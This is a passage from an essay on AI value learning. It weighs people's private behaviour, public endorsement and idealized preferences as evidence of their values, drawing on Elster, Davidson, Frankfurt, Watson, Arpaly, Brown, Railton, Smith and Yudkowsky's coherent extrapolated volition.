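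In a closer historical parallel to the discriminatory town, most white Americans in 1968 substantially overestimated how many other whites supported racial segregation, according to research cited by Bursztyn and colleagues.

### Arguments that need an audience

Defenders of public endorsement can accept all of this evidence, because their main arguments concern which attitudes a system should serve. *The Market and the Forum* (Elster, 1986) contrasts shopping with politics. Others have little reason to object when a shopper chooses between options that affect only him, but a citizen ranks outcomes that affect other people too, and they may reasonably object if he ranks them out of spite.

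Elster is largely sympathetic to the view that politics should change people's preferences through public discussion instead of just adding them up. The view, which he associates with the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, has two premises. The first is that people cannot argue in public that a policy is right simply because it benefits them, so they have to find reasons that others might share. The second is that if they keep professing concern for the common good, they will eventually come to feel it.

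*Arguing and Bargaining in Two Constituent Assemblies* (Elster, 2000) calls the pressure on selfish speakers to use impartial arguments "the civilizing force of hypocrisy". *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process* (Elster, 1995) gives examples from political parties. Large parties tend to prefer majority voting, which favours them, but they argue that the country needs stable government. Small parties prefer proportional elections and argue for them in terms of democracy and broad representation. Elster points out that nobody would gain from such appeals if nobody ever cared about the public interest.

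Damele argues in *Argumentative Hypocrisy and Constituent Debates* that speakers use this impartial language to persuade others, particularly people who have not taken a side. This suggests that hypocrisy will have a weaker civilizing effect where everyone already appears to be on the same side, as in the town.

Elster also doubts how much public discussion improves people's aims. There are usually several ways to promote the common good, and each brings an extra benefit to some group. That group may then sincerely come to believe that only its favourite policy works. A landlord who profits from the discriminatory norm, for example, might come to believe that it keeps the peace. A system that learned from his public reasoning would learn an impartial argument for a rule he supports because he profits from it.

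Publicity can also make people less willing to say what they think. The delegates who wrote the US Constitution in 1787 met in secret. James Madison later explained that if they had taken positions in public, they would have felt obliged to stick to them. The French assembly of 1789 debated in public, and its radicals insisted on roll-call votes so that lists of their opponents could circulate in Paris. Many delegates there spoke and voted against their convictions out of fear. Elster finds some exceptionally good discussion and some exceptionally hard bargaining in the American records, but neither in the French ones, where every speaker appealed to the public interest.

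Pitseys, in *Why the Deliberative Ideal Justifies Publicity*, accepts that publicity may undermine deliberation but argues that the ideal of deliberation justifies publicity anyway. That may be a good argument for opening a parliament to the public, but it does not make the speeches better evidence of what the speakers believe.

### Wishes that people leave out

An audience may also discourage people from pressing wishes that should not count. *Laundering preferences* (Goodin, 2010; first printed in 1986) starts with a problem for utilitarianism and other moral theories based on satisfying people's wants. If satisfaction is all that matters, such a theory cannot distinguish the value of feeding a starving person from the value of indulging his sadism. Goodin's solution is to "launder" preferences by filtering some out before adding up the rest. The economist John Harsanyi likewise excluded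 antisocial preferences.

As Elster describes Goodin's proposal, people can filter out their own perverse preferences through self-censorship. Someone who enjoys reading humiliating posts probably wouldn't ask the town to pay for more of them at a town meeting. Because he doesn't ask, no official has to decide which of his pleasures are perverse.

This goes against a common view of self-censorship. Elford (2026), in *What's Wrong With Self-Censorship?*, notes that debates about free speech now cover threats from society as well as from the state. *Self censorship for democrats* discusses the worry that self-censorship damages the public sphere by limiting what citizens can say to each other. Both effects seem likely, since the same pressure keeps the reader's request out of the meeting and the shopkeeper quiet about the norm.

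People may also keep quiet in public about wishes that ought to count. A tenant struggling to pay her rent wants it lowered for her own sake, but may not say so if her neighbours expect her to talk only about the common good. In *Conflict and Self-Interest in Deliberation*, Mansbridge argues that self-interest has a legitimate role in deliberation, because decisions about common concerns often affect who gets what. An AI system that learned only from statements about the common good would learn very little about who is made worse off by such decisions.

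### Consumers and citizens

The philosopher Mark Sagoff thinks it is a mistake to compare people's wants with their views on public questions, because these are different kinds of thing. In *The Economy of the Earth* (1988), he describes asking his students about Mineral King, a wild valley in California where Disney had planned a ski resort. Few wanted to visit the valley as it was, and many more would have gone to the resort. But almost all of them thought the government was wrong to let Disney build it.

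The students wanted to ski as consumers, but as citizens they had a view about what the country should do with its wild land. Sagoff argues that this view is a claim that the students can support with reasons and others can dispute, so an economist should not treat it as one more want to weigh against the demand for ski passes. A system that studied the students' holidays would learn where they liked to go, but not whether they thought the resort should exist.

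The distinction is convincing, but the example has a weakness. The students answered by raising their hands in a class on environmental ethics, where anyone who favoured the resort had a good reason to keep their hand down.

### Reticence and the inner life

In his essay "Concealment and Exposure", Thomas Nagel argues that what people hold back in public is not always what they really think. According to Metapsychology's book review, *Concealment And Exposure*, Nagel considers restraint very different from dishonesty because people publicly understand and share the norms about what to leave unsaid. For example, a guest who thanks her host for a lovely evening after a dull dinner is not deceiving him, because he knows that guests customarily say this.

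Nagel also denies that the guest's boredom is her true self and her politeness a mask. People have all sorts of passing thoughts, and choosing which ones to express is as much a part of them as having the thoughts. A system that knew everything the guest thought would still have to recognise that she chose to be kind. Similarly, the reader's late-night browsing does not necessarily reveal who he is any better than his telling friends that humiliation is wrong.

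The official can't use this defence, though. Mahon's *Secrets vs. Lies* examines the common belief that keeping secrets is generally permissible and lying is generally wrong. The shopkeeper keeps a secret, but the official affirms something he does not believe. His listeners also have no shared understanding that such speeches are a formality. Each opponent of the norm therefore assumes the others mean what they say, and misjudges them much as most of the men in Riyadh misjudged their neighbours.

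### Norms that others could accept

Elster, Goodin, Sagoff and Nagel give different reasons for valuing what people are prepared to say to others, but they all assume that people who live together need norms they can defend to one another. This is plausible for rules about how to treat people, but much less so for tastes, because nobody owes others a justification for liking opera. So the case for relying on what people publicly endorse is strongest where one person's preferences affect somebody else.

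A norm is easy to defend to people who benefit from it. The official defended his norm at a council meeting and his colleagues approved, so the premise seems at first to support it. The delegates to Pennsylvania's constitutional convention also acted openly in 1838 when they voted to deny Black men the vote. A harder test is whether a norm's supporters could defend it to the people it disadvantages, who may be missing from the meeting or too frightened to reply. Elster attributes to Habermas the view that free and rational discussion is possible only in a society without political or economic domination, a standard no real town meets.

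So this premise favours norms that would survive an open challenge, and a public statement is often weak evidence that a norm would survive one. A developer could look for better evidence, such as whether critics have spoken out and kept their jobs, whether the disadvantaged group endorses the norm when its members can answer safely, and whether supporters would accept their own reasons if the rule worked against them. The official's norm would probably fail all three tests. The reader's norm against public humiliation would do much better, because he could defend it to the people in the posts.

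This explains how a system could follow the norms that a town openly affirms but leave out a discriminatory one. It also means that public endorsement alone no longer determines which norms the system follows. Someone has to decide whose acceptance matters and what counts as a good reason, and they cannot settle those moral questions from the town's statements.

### Voting as cheering

Even without social pressure, a person may affirm a norm with little regard for its consequences. Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky make this argument about voting in *Democracy and Decision* (1993). Suppose a proposed tax would cost a voter $1,000, and her vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the result. On average, supporting the tax costs her a hundredth of a cent. She can vote for it because she likes to think of herself as generous, or against it because she dislikes the people who support it.

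Brennan and Lomasky compare voters to fans cheering at a match. The fans know that one cheer won't win the game, but they enjoy showing which side they are on. This enjoyment differs from Kuran's expressive payoff, which people get from being truthful. A voter who would oppose the tax if the choice were hers alone can still enjoy supporting it.

Sagoff's students were in a similar position, since they gave up nothing by opposing the resort. Some might have answered differently if opposing it had meant giving up their own skiing holiday. The same worry applies to surveys that companies use to rank posts, if one person's answer barely affects the ranking.

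Talk without consequences has an advantage, though, because it gives people less reason to protect their own interests. A landlord with one vote among millions can admit that a profitable norm is unjust without losing any rent. To find out whether he means it, a researcher would have to make him give something up to admit it. The choice in Riyadh did this on a small scale, with a $5 gift card. More men gave up the card after learning what their neighbours thought, so even this choice depended partly on what they believed about others.

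### Thinking it over anonymously

Anonymous reflective endorsement might keep much of the value of public endorsement without the social pressure. A developer would give people information and time to think, ask which norms they would want everyone to follow, and make the answers untraceable. The official could then say what he believes. In Saudi Arabia, ordinary survey anonymity seems to have been enough, because the list experiment gave almost the same figure as the direct question.

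People might also find it easier to change their minds in private. Damele describes how Amintore Fanfani, a Christian Democrat who helped write Italy's post-war constitution, signed a motion to keep general political programmes out of the text. In a closed commission, he then partly accepted the opposite view, which the communist leader Palmiro Togliatti had defended. Damele thinks this would have been very difficult in a public session of the full assembly.

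But people who answer anonymously do not have to justify themselves to anyone. A resident could endorse the discriminatory norm because it raises the price of his house, without needing a reason he could give the family it keeps out. Elster expects secrecy to shift discussion from impartial argument towards bargaining for much the same reason. A developer could ask for written reasons and publish them without names, though nobody could then hold the writers to those reasons.

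People thinking alone may also miss objections that others would have raised. The Abbé Sieyès, a leading member of the French assembly, ridiculed the idea of citizens forming opinions at home, voting, and going home to reconsider if there was no majority, all without ever listening to each other. Elster recommends that assemblies writing constitutions hold some discussions in secret and others in public, and thinks Spain may have come closest to the right balance in 1978. A similar mixture might suit people negotiating standards for AI systems, who could argue in the open and give their final answers anonymously.

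Someone would also have to publish the totals. If the researchers in Riyadh had not shared the 87% figure, the men would have kept their mistaken beliefs about their neighbours. An AI system that served a hidden majority without revealing that it existed could leave its members just as isolated, even if it understood their values perfectly.

Anonymity also can't undo changes that social pressure has already made to people's beliefs. Kuran argues that people who hide their objections to a norm also hide the facts and arguments behind them, so the next generation may never hear the case against the norm and may support it sincerely. Elster similarly worries that the secret ballot protects people who disagree with the majority but does not stop them from adopting its views. In a town where this had happened, a list experiment would find the same support for discrimination as a show of hands,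 because the support would be genuine.

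## Acting against one's own judgement

Akrasia, or acting against one's own judgement, is the main reason to distrust what people do in private, just as social pressure is the main reason to distrust what they endorse in public. The reader of humiliating posts is akratic if he opens another thread while thinking he ought to close the site and go to bed.

Some philosophers have denied that anyone ever acts against their own judgement. Others accept that people do, but think that a person who does so sometimes has better values than their judgement suggests.

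### What counts as akrasia

Most of the recent debate starts from Davidson (1969), *How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) quotes his definition, which has three conditions. A person acts akratically in doing b if:

- she does b intentionally,
- she believes that she could do something else, a, instead, and
- she judges that, all things considered, a would be better than b.

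Several other things can look like akrasia from outside.

| What is going on | The reader at eleven at night |
|---|---|
| Akrasia | He thinks he ought to stop, knows that he could, and opens the thread |
| Change of mind | He decides that after such a day he has earned it, and regrets it in the morning |
| Compulsion | He could not stop if he tried |
| Ignorance | He believes that the people in the posts are actors who agreed to take part |
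| Insincerity | He says "I really ought to stop" because his friends would say so, and thinks nothing of the kind |

His browsing record would be the same in every row, but a system meant to serve him would have to respond differently in each case. If he doesn't know who the people are, it could tell him. If he is insincere, his clicks are better evidence of his values than his words are.

Changes of mind may be the most common of these. According to a review of *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Richard Holton argues that people who give in to ordinary temptation typically come to think, at that moment, that giving in is best, while addicts more often go on thinking that they should abstain. If he is right, many late-night clicks match the reader's judgement at the time, and the conflict is between that judgement and the one he makes the next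 morning.

Akrasia also doesn't have to involve choosing pleasure over duty. Davidson recommends thinking about cases where morality is irrelevant or favours the action the person judges to be worse. In his example, a man relaxing in bed remembers that he hasn't brushed his teeth. He judges that it would be better, all things considered, to stay where he is, but gets up anyway. According to an abstract of the essay, Davidson thinks an excessive sense of duty can overcome people who know that pleasure is the better course. A system that treated every enjoyable click as a lapse, and every midnight reply to a work email as an expression of the user's values, would draw the opposite of the right conclusion about such people.

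### How it is possible

The philosopher R. M. Hare argued in 1952 that akrasia, acting against one's own judgement, is impossible. He held that the surest way to learn a person's moral principles is to study what the person does, and he meant this more strictly than most defenders of behavioural evidence would. Hare thought that judgements about what one ought to do exist to guide conduct, so "I ought to stop" entails a command to oneself, "let me stop". He also thought that nobody sincerely accepts such a command and then disobeys it when able to obey. On this view, someone who says he ought to stop reading but carries on either can't stop or doesn't really think he should.

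Hare's two explanations don't seem to cover every case. If they did, every free choice, including every free click, would reveal what the chooser sincerely thought best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites J. L. Austin's example of a dinner where the ice cream is divided into one segment per guest, and Austin takes two. He may well be going against his principles, but he doesn't snatch the ice cream or wolf it down, and he points out that people often give in to temptation calmly.

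Davidson was certain that akrasia happens, but he also found two principles plausible that seem to rule it out:

- **P1.** If a person wants to do a more than b, and believes she is free to do either, then she will do a if she intentionally does either of them.
- **P2.** If a person judges that a would be better than b, then she wants to do a more than b.

Together, these imply that nobody who judges a to be better will freely and intentionally do b. Davidson reconciles this with akrasia by distinguishing the judgement "a is better than b" from the judgement "in the light of everything I have considered, a is better than b". The Stanford Encyclopedia compares the second to Hercule Poirot noting that all his evidence points to Colonel Mustard, without yet concluding that Mustard did it. Similarly, the akratic person sees that her reasons favour a but never concludes that a is better. She doesn't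 contradict herself, but she is irrational because she breaks what Davidson calls the principle of continence, which is to do what you judge best on all the available reasons.

This would matter for value learning because, if Davidson is right, the reader's "I ought to stop" only summarises the case against the posts, and he hasn't made up his mind. But Michael Bratman describes a drinker, Sam, who seems to have made up his mind. Sam has to be up early with a clear head, and tells a friend, "I think it would be best to abstain. Still, I'm drinking." Most later philosophers think that cases like Sam's exist and that Davidson's account doesn't allow for them.

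If judging something best had no more connection to action than judging a stone to be the roundest in the area, Sam's akrasia would puzzle nobody, but it would also be hard to see why an AI system should take his judgement into account. Alfred Mele takes a more moderate view, on which people are usually, but not always, most motivated to do what they judge best. A reward that seems close, such as the next post in a feed, which is always available almost immediately, can attract people more strongly than they think it deserves.

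### Broken resolutions

Holton thinks philosophers are wrong to equate weakness of will with akrasia, which is acting against one's own judgement. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* (2003), he imagines a man who accepts all the arguments for giving up meat but eats it anyway. The man is weak-willed if he has repeatedly vowed to stop and gives in every time he sees a rare steak. If he instead cheerfully admits that he is inconsistent and has never intended to stop, he is akratic and something is wrong with him, but most people would not call it weakness of will.

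Only the first man has a resolution, which Holton defines as an intention formed partly to defeat the contrary desires people expect to have later. Weakness of will, for Holton, is unreasonably revising a resolution because of those very desires. Sometimes the revision is reasonable. Someone who resolves to go without water for two days, just to see what it feels like, and is desperately thirsty after one, would be stubborn to persist.

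In *What in the world is weakness of will?* (2012), Joshua May and Holton report experiments on how people use the phrase "weakness of will". They conclude that neither Holton's earlier account nor a rival one by Mele was quite right, and that people apply the phrase based on several factors rather than a single definition.

Resolutions are still useful to a developer because they can leave a record. If the reader sets a 20-minute limit at breakfast and overrides it at night, the site has evidence of both the intention and the failure to keep it, without anyone having to ask what he judged best at the time. But the override alone doesn't prove weakness. He might have stayed online because a friend was in hospital and the family was posting news. Someone still has to decide whether it was reasonable to drop the limit.

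### The argument from akrasia

The case for preferring judgement to behaviour goes like this:

1. Some of what people do is akratic.
2. Akratic behaviour misrepresents what people value.
3. So where a person's behaviour conflicts with their judgement, an AI system should follow the judgement.

Sam and Austin make the first premise hard to deny, but the premise is only that some behaviour is akratic, while the conclusion covers every conflict. Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents…*, note that many users complain about heated moral debate online but still engage with posts that outrage them. They suggest that these users may underestimate the long-run harms, have no good alternative, or give in to impulse. Only the last sounds like akrasia. A user with no good alternative hasn't gone against his judgement, since he may rightly think an angry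 discussion is better than none.

The conclusion also has to be about sincere judgements, which rules out the town official's speeches. A speech of his could even be the akratic act. If he thinks it would be best to speak out, but loses his nerve at the meeting and defends the norm, then he has acted against his judgement by making a public statement. (If he thinks that keeping his job matters more, he is being dishonest, but he isn't akratic.)

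With these repairs, the argument depends mostly on its second premise. Whether that premise is true depends on what makes one side of someone who is divided count as what they value.

### Three addicts

The best-known answer is in Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). People want things, and they also want to have, or not to have, certain desires. Frankfurt calls this second kind of want a second-order desire. The important ones for him are second-order volitions, in which a person wants a particular desire to move him to act. Someone can have a second-order desire without the corresponding volition. For example, a doctor who treats addicts might want to crave the drug, to understand his patients, without wanting the craving to make him take it.

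Frankfurt describes three people with the same irresistible addiction.

- The unwilling addict wants the drug and also wants to refrain, and he wants the second desire to win. He tries everything he can think of to stop, and always fails.
- The wanton addict may have the same two desires, but doesn't care which of them wins.
- The willing addict is delighted with his addiction. If it began to fade, he would take steps to renew it.

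All three take the drug whenever the craving comes, so their records of drug use would be identical. Frankfurt says that the unwilling addict makes the desire to refrain "more truly his own" and can meaningfully say that the craving moves him against his will. On this view, the second premise is true of the unwilling addict and false of the willing one. It is not really true or false of the wanton, because he has taken no side that his behaviour could misrepresent.

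Frankfurt's descriptions suggest that behaviour can distinguish the three addicts. All of them give in to the craving, but the unwilling addict also throws his supply away and asks for treatment, while the willing one guards his.

The reader could be any of the three. If he hides the site's icon, blocks the site on his work computer and gets angry with himself on the nights he goes back, he is probably unwilling. His sincere belief in a norm against public humiliation isn't enough to show this, because someone can approve of a norm without caring whether his own desires comply with it.

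### Why a higher desire should count for more

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, agrees with Frankfurt that people's own wills can obstruct them, but objects to his explanation. Watson argues that a second-order volition is just another desire, so adding it to the conflict doesn't explain why any of the competing desires should count as what the person really wants. Someone could be as indifferent to which of his second-order desires wins as the wanton addict is to his cravings. Desires of a third or higher order would raise the same problem.

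Frankfurt had anticipated this objection. He replied that a person can identify with a desire so decisively that the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, leaving no further question to ask. Watson finds this reply either lame or self-defeating. If it just means that the person refuses to consider any higher-order desires, the stopping point is arbitrary. If the commitment is what matters, the orders of desire are unnecessary, because people can commit themselves directly to a course of action.

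Watson distinguishes wanting from valuing. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet, yet see nothing good in doing so, not even a slight good that other considerations outweigh. Watson suggests that a person's values are the principles and ends they would describe, when calm and not deceiving themselves, as making for a good, fulfilling and defensible life.

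A developer following Frankfurt's theory would ask the reader, "Do you want to be moved by your desire for these posts?" One following Watson's would ask, "Are these posts worth reading?" Watson thinks that people usually start with the second kind of question and only then form views about their desires. This seems right, since people choosing a book in a shop rarely ask which of their desires they would like to act on.

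He also has a better answer to the regress. A person can reject some of their values only from the standpoint of other values they hold, so they can't step back from all of them at once and still have a point of view. This gives values a special status without requiring an endless series of higher desires. However, it doesn't show that the judgements a person can articulate include everything they value.

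Watson distinguishes values from conscience. People can be as estranged from what their upbringing taught them as from their appetites. Someone may feel guilty about divorce, and even call it wicked, while seeing no justification for staying married. For Watson, this attitude is a leftover of upbringing and not a value, even though the person expresses it in moral language. An AI system that counted every expression of guilt or disapproval as the person's own judgement would often learn attitudes that the person was taught but does not endorse.

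### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he morally ought to turn him in. When Huck has a chance to hand Jim over, he finds that he can't do it. He thinks worse of himself for this, but most readers think he acts well.

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett discussed the case in 1974, and Nomy Arpaly developed an influential reading of it in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003). Arpaly argues that Huck deserves moral credit because his reluctance comes from seeing Jim as a person like himself, which he learned from their time together, and not from a random impulse. That is a very good reason not to betray Jim, although Huck has never learned to think of it as a moral reason. When Huck judged that he should betray Jim, he took account of the property rights of the woman who claimed to own Jim but left out Jim's friendship.

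Arpaly gives a more everyday case in an earlier article. Emily has always thought it best to finish her doctorate in chemistry. Whenever she reconsiders, she discounts how restless and sad the programme makes her and decides she should carry on. But her talents don't suit the work, and the people who thrive in the programme are very different from her. One day she quits on impulse. Arpaly writes that a person's best judgement is "just another belief". She thinks quitting is the rational thing for Emily to do, even though Emily can't explain it, because it fits more of Emily's beliefs and desires than staying would.

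Defenders of the traditional view reply that Huck and Emily still reason badly, because anyone who decides what they have most reason to do and then does something else has made a mistake, even if things turn out well. They may be right about rationality, but that doesn't make the second premise true. Huck can reason badly and still show, by protecting Jim, that he cares about him.

A follower of Watson has a stronger reply, which is that Huck's belief about returning slaves is a product of his upbringing and so was never one of his values. This would save the premise for Huck, at a price. Huck believes it sincerely, and if someone had asked him in a cool moment he would have defended it. Nearly every moral belief owes something to upbringing, so a developer would need a way to tell which ones the person has made their own. (Full-information theories would ask instead what Huck would think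 if he knew and understood more.)

It seems better to give up the premise as a general claim, because akratic behaviour sometimes misrepresents what people value and sometimes reveals values that their judgement has left out. Arpaly's discussion of Emily suggests a rough test, which is how well the action fits with the person's other beliefs and concerns.

The original reader does badly on that test because his nightly habit fits poorly with his other attitudes. He sincerely thinks that public humiliation is wrong, and presumably wouldn't want to be the subject of such a post. Frankfurt, Watson and Arpaly would probably all say that a system shouldn't treat the habit as his view of how people should live. A different reader might have grown up in a family that condemned all novels as wicked. He still believes they are, but he reads them every night, and they have made him kinder and more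 curious. On Frankfurt's theory, his wish to stop is what represents him, while on Arpaly's, his novel reading also carries some weight.

The official could also resemble Huck. Suppose he defends the discriminatory norm because he sincerely thinks it is right. But when a family that the norm excludes comes to his office, he can't bring himself to turn them away, and afterwards he scolds himself for being soft. A system that always followed sincere judgement over behaviour would learn discrimination from him. Anonymity wouldn't help, because he means what he says.

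### Who decides which side is authentic

Most readers side with the addict's judgement and with Huck's feelings. They also disapprove of the addiction and approve of helping Jim, so perhaps they first decide which part of the person is good and then call that part the real person.

George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe reported three experiments in *Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014). In the first, participants were more likely to see someone's true self in behaviour they considered morally good than in behaviour they considered bad. The same tendency appeared in the second, where participants' own moral values also affected what they took another person's true self to be.

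The third experiment separated beliefs from feelings. Participants read about a man named Mark. In one version, Mark believes that homosexuality is wrong but is attracted to other men. In the other, he believes that homosexuality is perfectly acceptable but has negative feelings about same-sex couples. Liberals were more inclined than conservatives to assign the attraction to Mark's true self in the first version, and the accepting belief in the second. Participants were therefore not simply equating the true self with feelings or with considered beliefs, because they would then have picked the same kind of mental state in both versions, whatever their politics.

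These findings are about how observers talk, and they don't show that nobody has a true self. But they are a problem for a designer who plans to settle conflicts between behaviour and judgement by asking which is authentic, because designers could read their own values into the user while believing they were only describing him. A team that disapproved of humiliating posts would conclude that the reader's real self wanted fewer of them, while a team that disapproved of puritanism might conclude that his real self enjoyed them.

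Watson's distinction is particularly vulnerable to this. It allows a system to discount a moral belief that a person holds only because of upbringing, and designers may be quicker to attribute beliefs to upbringing when they dislike them.

One reply is to let the user decide. If the reader says that the habit isn't really him, his approval and disapproval settle what he values, as they should. This is a good answer for the reader, but it would have Huck turn Jim in, because Huck believes he ought to.

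A designer could also choose a rule before seeing what it will apply to. For example, a site might enforce any limit that a user set at least a day earlier, whether the user wants fewer humiliating posts or less news about a politician the designer admires. Designers could check such a rule by reversing the politics of an example and seeing whether they still liked the result. This guards against favouritism, though it doesn't show that users' earlier limits are the right thing to enforce.

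The most convincing reply, at least for cases like Huck's, is to stop relying on authenticity. A system shouldn't help return Jim to slavery, even if Huck's deepest self wanted it to. Saying so openly lets other people dispute a moral judgement that would otherwise be disguised. It also changes the question from what the evidence shows about Huck to what a system ought to serve.

### Second-order desires and recommendations

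*Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) applies Frankfurt's distinction to the algorithms that choose what people see online. Brown argues that these algorithms affect whether people can be authentic. He treats authenticity as having several dimensions, two of which matter here: acting on desires you reflectively endorse, and understanding yourself.

Brown thinks current recommenders do badly on the first because they learn mainly from signals such as clicks, likes and viewing time. He imagines scrolling past one video and then stopping at another for twelve seconds. He might enjoy videos like the second and want more. The second might have caught his eye even though he has no preference between the two. He might think it a waste of time and prefer videos like the one he skipped, or think both a waste and prefer a third kind. He might have been hate-watching, or not watching at all because his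 spouse had started talking to him. The recommender records the same twelve seconds in each case, and is likely to show him more videos like the second.

Brown takes the underlying point from Sen's criticism of revealed preference theory. Someone who sees a smoker light a cigarette can't tell whether the smoker is enjoying a reward or ashamed of having bought another pack. Brown adds that watching something for twelve seconds hardly counts as a choice, since people don't decide what catches their eye. Much of what a feed records may therefore not be akratic, because akrasia requires an intentional act.

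Brown concludes that second-order preferences "cannot be inferred" from the behavioural data that recommenders primarily use. This is convincing for viewing time and most clicks, but it would be too strong as a claim about behaviour in general. Frankfurt's addicts can be told apart by what they do about their own desires, and people also act on their desires in this way when they delete apps, hide accounts and set limits. Brown cites an experiment in which 78% of participants set limits on their phone use that they couldn't easily override, and kept using them for weeks without being paid to. Those limits are evidence about second-order desires that scrolling data doesn't provide.

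He thinks that a recommender designed to support authenticity would almost have to ask users what they want it to show them. Their answers would need some caution. Frankfurt says in a footnote that second-order volitions need not be moral, and that people can form them capriciously, without serious thought about what is at stake. Brown accepts that some preferences form only when somebody asks about them. He describes an unfulfilled lawyer who comes to want to be a painter after a colleague asks whether she always saw herself practising law. If a feed asked its users such questions, the wording might shape the desires that the questions were meant to reveal.

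People can also learn things from their behaviour that their considered views have missed. Brown describes Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realised she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines and Spotify suggested a playlist it described as "sapphic". The recommendations led House to question her sexuality, and she reached her answer by thinking about herself rather than simply trusting the algorithm.

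Users can easily misread such hints because they don't know why they are shown particular posts. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim living in London, who notices that her feed is full of posts for conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative and starts to avoid her relatives. But she may have been shown the posts because of her neighbourhood. Brown therefore wants recommenders to show what "users like you" means, and in particular whether those users are similar in behaviour or in location.

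Brown admits that giving people more control could conflict with helping them understand themselves. If Spotify had played only what House asked for, she would probably never have seen the playlist, since she had no reason to request it. He suggests that a feed could instead tell users which groups' tastes their behaviour resembles and ask whether they want to see more.

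## What people would want after ideal reflection

Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, shows that people can get what they want without benefiting from it. In one example, a woman desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, but doesn't know that the two are incompatible and that the marriage would be unhappy. If she is open about her wish, her private behaviour and public endorsement will agree, and both will mislead anyone who tries to learn from them what would be good for her.

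Many philosophers and economists would instead ask what a person would want if they knew the facts and thought clearly. In theories based on such idealized preferences, what people do and what they endorse are at most clues to what they would want on reflection.

Preferences after ideal reflection also cover things that people have never considered. Sobel imagines that he would love pineapple but has never tasted it and has no desire to try it. Neither what he buys nor what he says would show this preference.

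A similar argument applies to moral attitudes. The blog post *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) objects to the view that an act is wrong for you simply because you disapprove of it. On that view, your moral attitudes could never be mistaken, so you would have no reason to reflect on them.

### Four ways to idealize

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt described a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly confronts a desire with the relevant information available at the time, as vividly as possible and at the right moments. Nobody praises, rewards or lectures them, because Brandt wanted any change in the desire to come from the information alone. He called a desire rational if it would survive this process, and irrational otherwise.

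Each time the reader of humiliating posts wanted to open one, he would have to picture the person in it reading the comments, and his desire might well fade. Brandt wanted to remove desires and aversions caused by false beliefs or untypical experiences, such as a lifelong dislike of dogs that began with one bite. Some desires from childhood may be too deep for any information to change, and Brandt accepted that these would count as rational.

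Harsanyi distinguished people's manifest preferences from their true ones. Manifest preferences are the ones people's behaviour shows, including any based on factual errors, careless reasoning or strong emotion. True preferences are the ones people would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. On this account, a site that learns from clicks learns manifest preferences at best.

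Harsanyi also excluded some true preferences from his version of utilitarianism: those based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice, however well informed. He argued that utilitarians care about other people's preferences out of goodwill, which doesn't oblige anyone to help one person hurt another. That is a reasonable moral position, but it doesn't correct any mistake by the sadist. If the reader enjoys the cruelty of the posts, and would still enjoy it if he knew all the facts, only this moral exclusion would remove his preference.

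Peter Railton treats the improved self as an adviser. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer 2011) states his view this way: something is good for me if and only if my fully informed self, contemplating my situation, would want me to want it. *Moral Realism* (Railton 1986) gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie does not realise he is dehydrated, and milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed version of him, Lonnie-Plus, would want him to want clear fluids.

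In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argues that what people have reason to do in their actual circumstances is what they would want themselves to do there if they were fully rational. Being fully rational means having no false beliefs, having all the relevant true ones, and deliberating well, which includes making one's desires more coherent and unified. Smith's adviser, the person's fully rational self, therefore corrects inner conflict as well as ignorance. Smith also thinks that all fully rational people would want the same things done in the same circumstances, whereas Railton allows the advice to depend on what the particular person is like.

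### Advice and example

Railton and Smith both ask what the ideal self would want for the actual person, which can be very different from what the ideal self would choose for itself.

An ideal version of the reader who had perfect self-control would want an unrestricted account for himself, because he could read one news story and close the site. If a system gave the actual reader the same account, he would stay up past midnight. When advising the actual reader, the ideal self would allow for this weakness and would probably want him to have a 20-minute limit.

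Smith makes the same point with Watson's angry squash player. A perfectly rational player would walk over and shake his opponent's hand, but the actual player might hit his opponent if he got that close. A rational adviser would therefore want him to leave the court.

Shemmer argues that such advice is also limited by what the adviser could reliably convey to the person being advised. The adviser can't reasonably want someone to want something that it would be irrational for them to want, and whether it is irrational depends on how they could come to want it. Lonnie-Plus easily meets this condition, because Lonnie can understand the message "you're dehydrated". An adviser whose reasons depended on experiences that Lonnie could neither have nor imagine would be much less able to advise him.

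### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known proposal for giving an AI system an idealized target is coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. Yudkowsky (2004) suggested it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* for a future AI powerful enough to shape the whole world. Such a system would start from the wishes humanity would have if people knew more, thought faster, had matured further together, and were closer to the people they would like to be.

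Yudkowsky introduces the idea with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he wrongly guesses that the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B, so handing over box A would give Fred what he asked for without helping him.

In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve and explains that Steve hurts people. Yudkowsky supposes that someone could look inside Fred's mind and see that his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and would be horrified by his plan if he hated Steve less. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition. This conclusion overrides Fred's decision and his stated reason, but it relies heavily on his belief about hatred, which he also endorses.

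Extrapolations like these can go wrong, so Yudkowsky suggests three rough measures of how far to trust them:

- **Spread** is how unpredictable the result is. Fred might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow.
- **Muddle** is how far the person contradicts himself. Fred might want a banana only as long as he doesn't have one.
- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. At a short distance he would readily agree, and at a long one he would find it incomprehensible.

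The system would then look for wishes that cohere across humanity. Unlike a majority vote, it would also consider how strong and clear each wish is. A strong, clear wish held by 10% of people might outweigh a slight, muddled one held by 60%.

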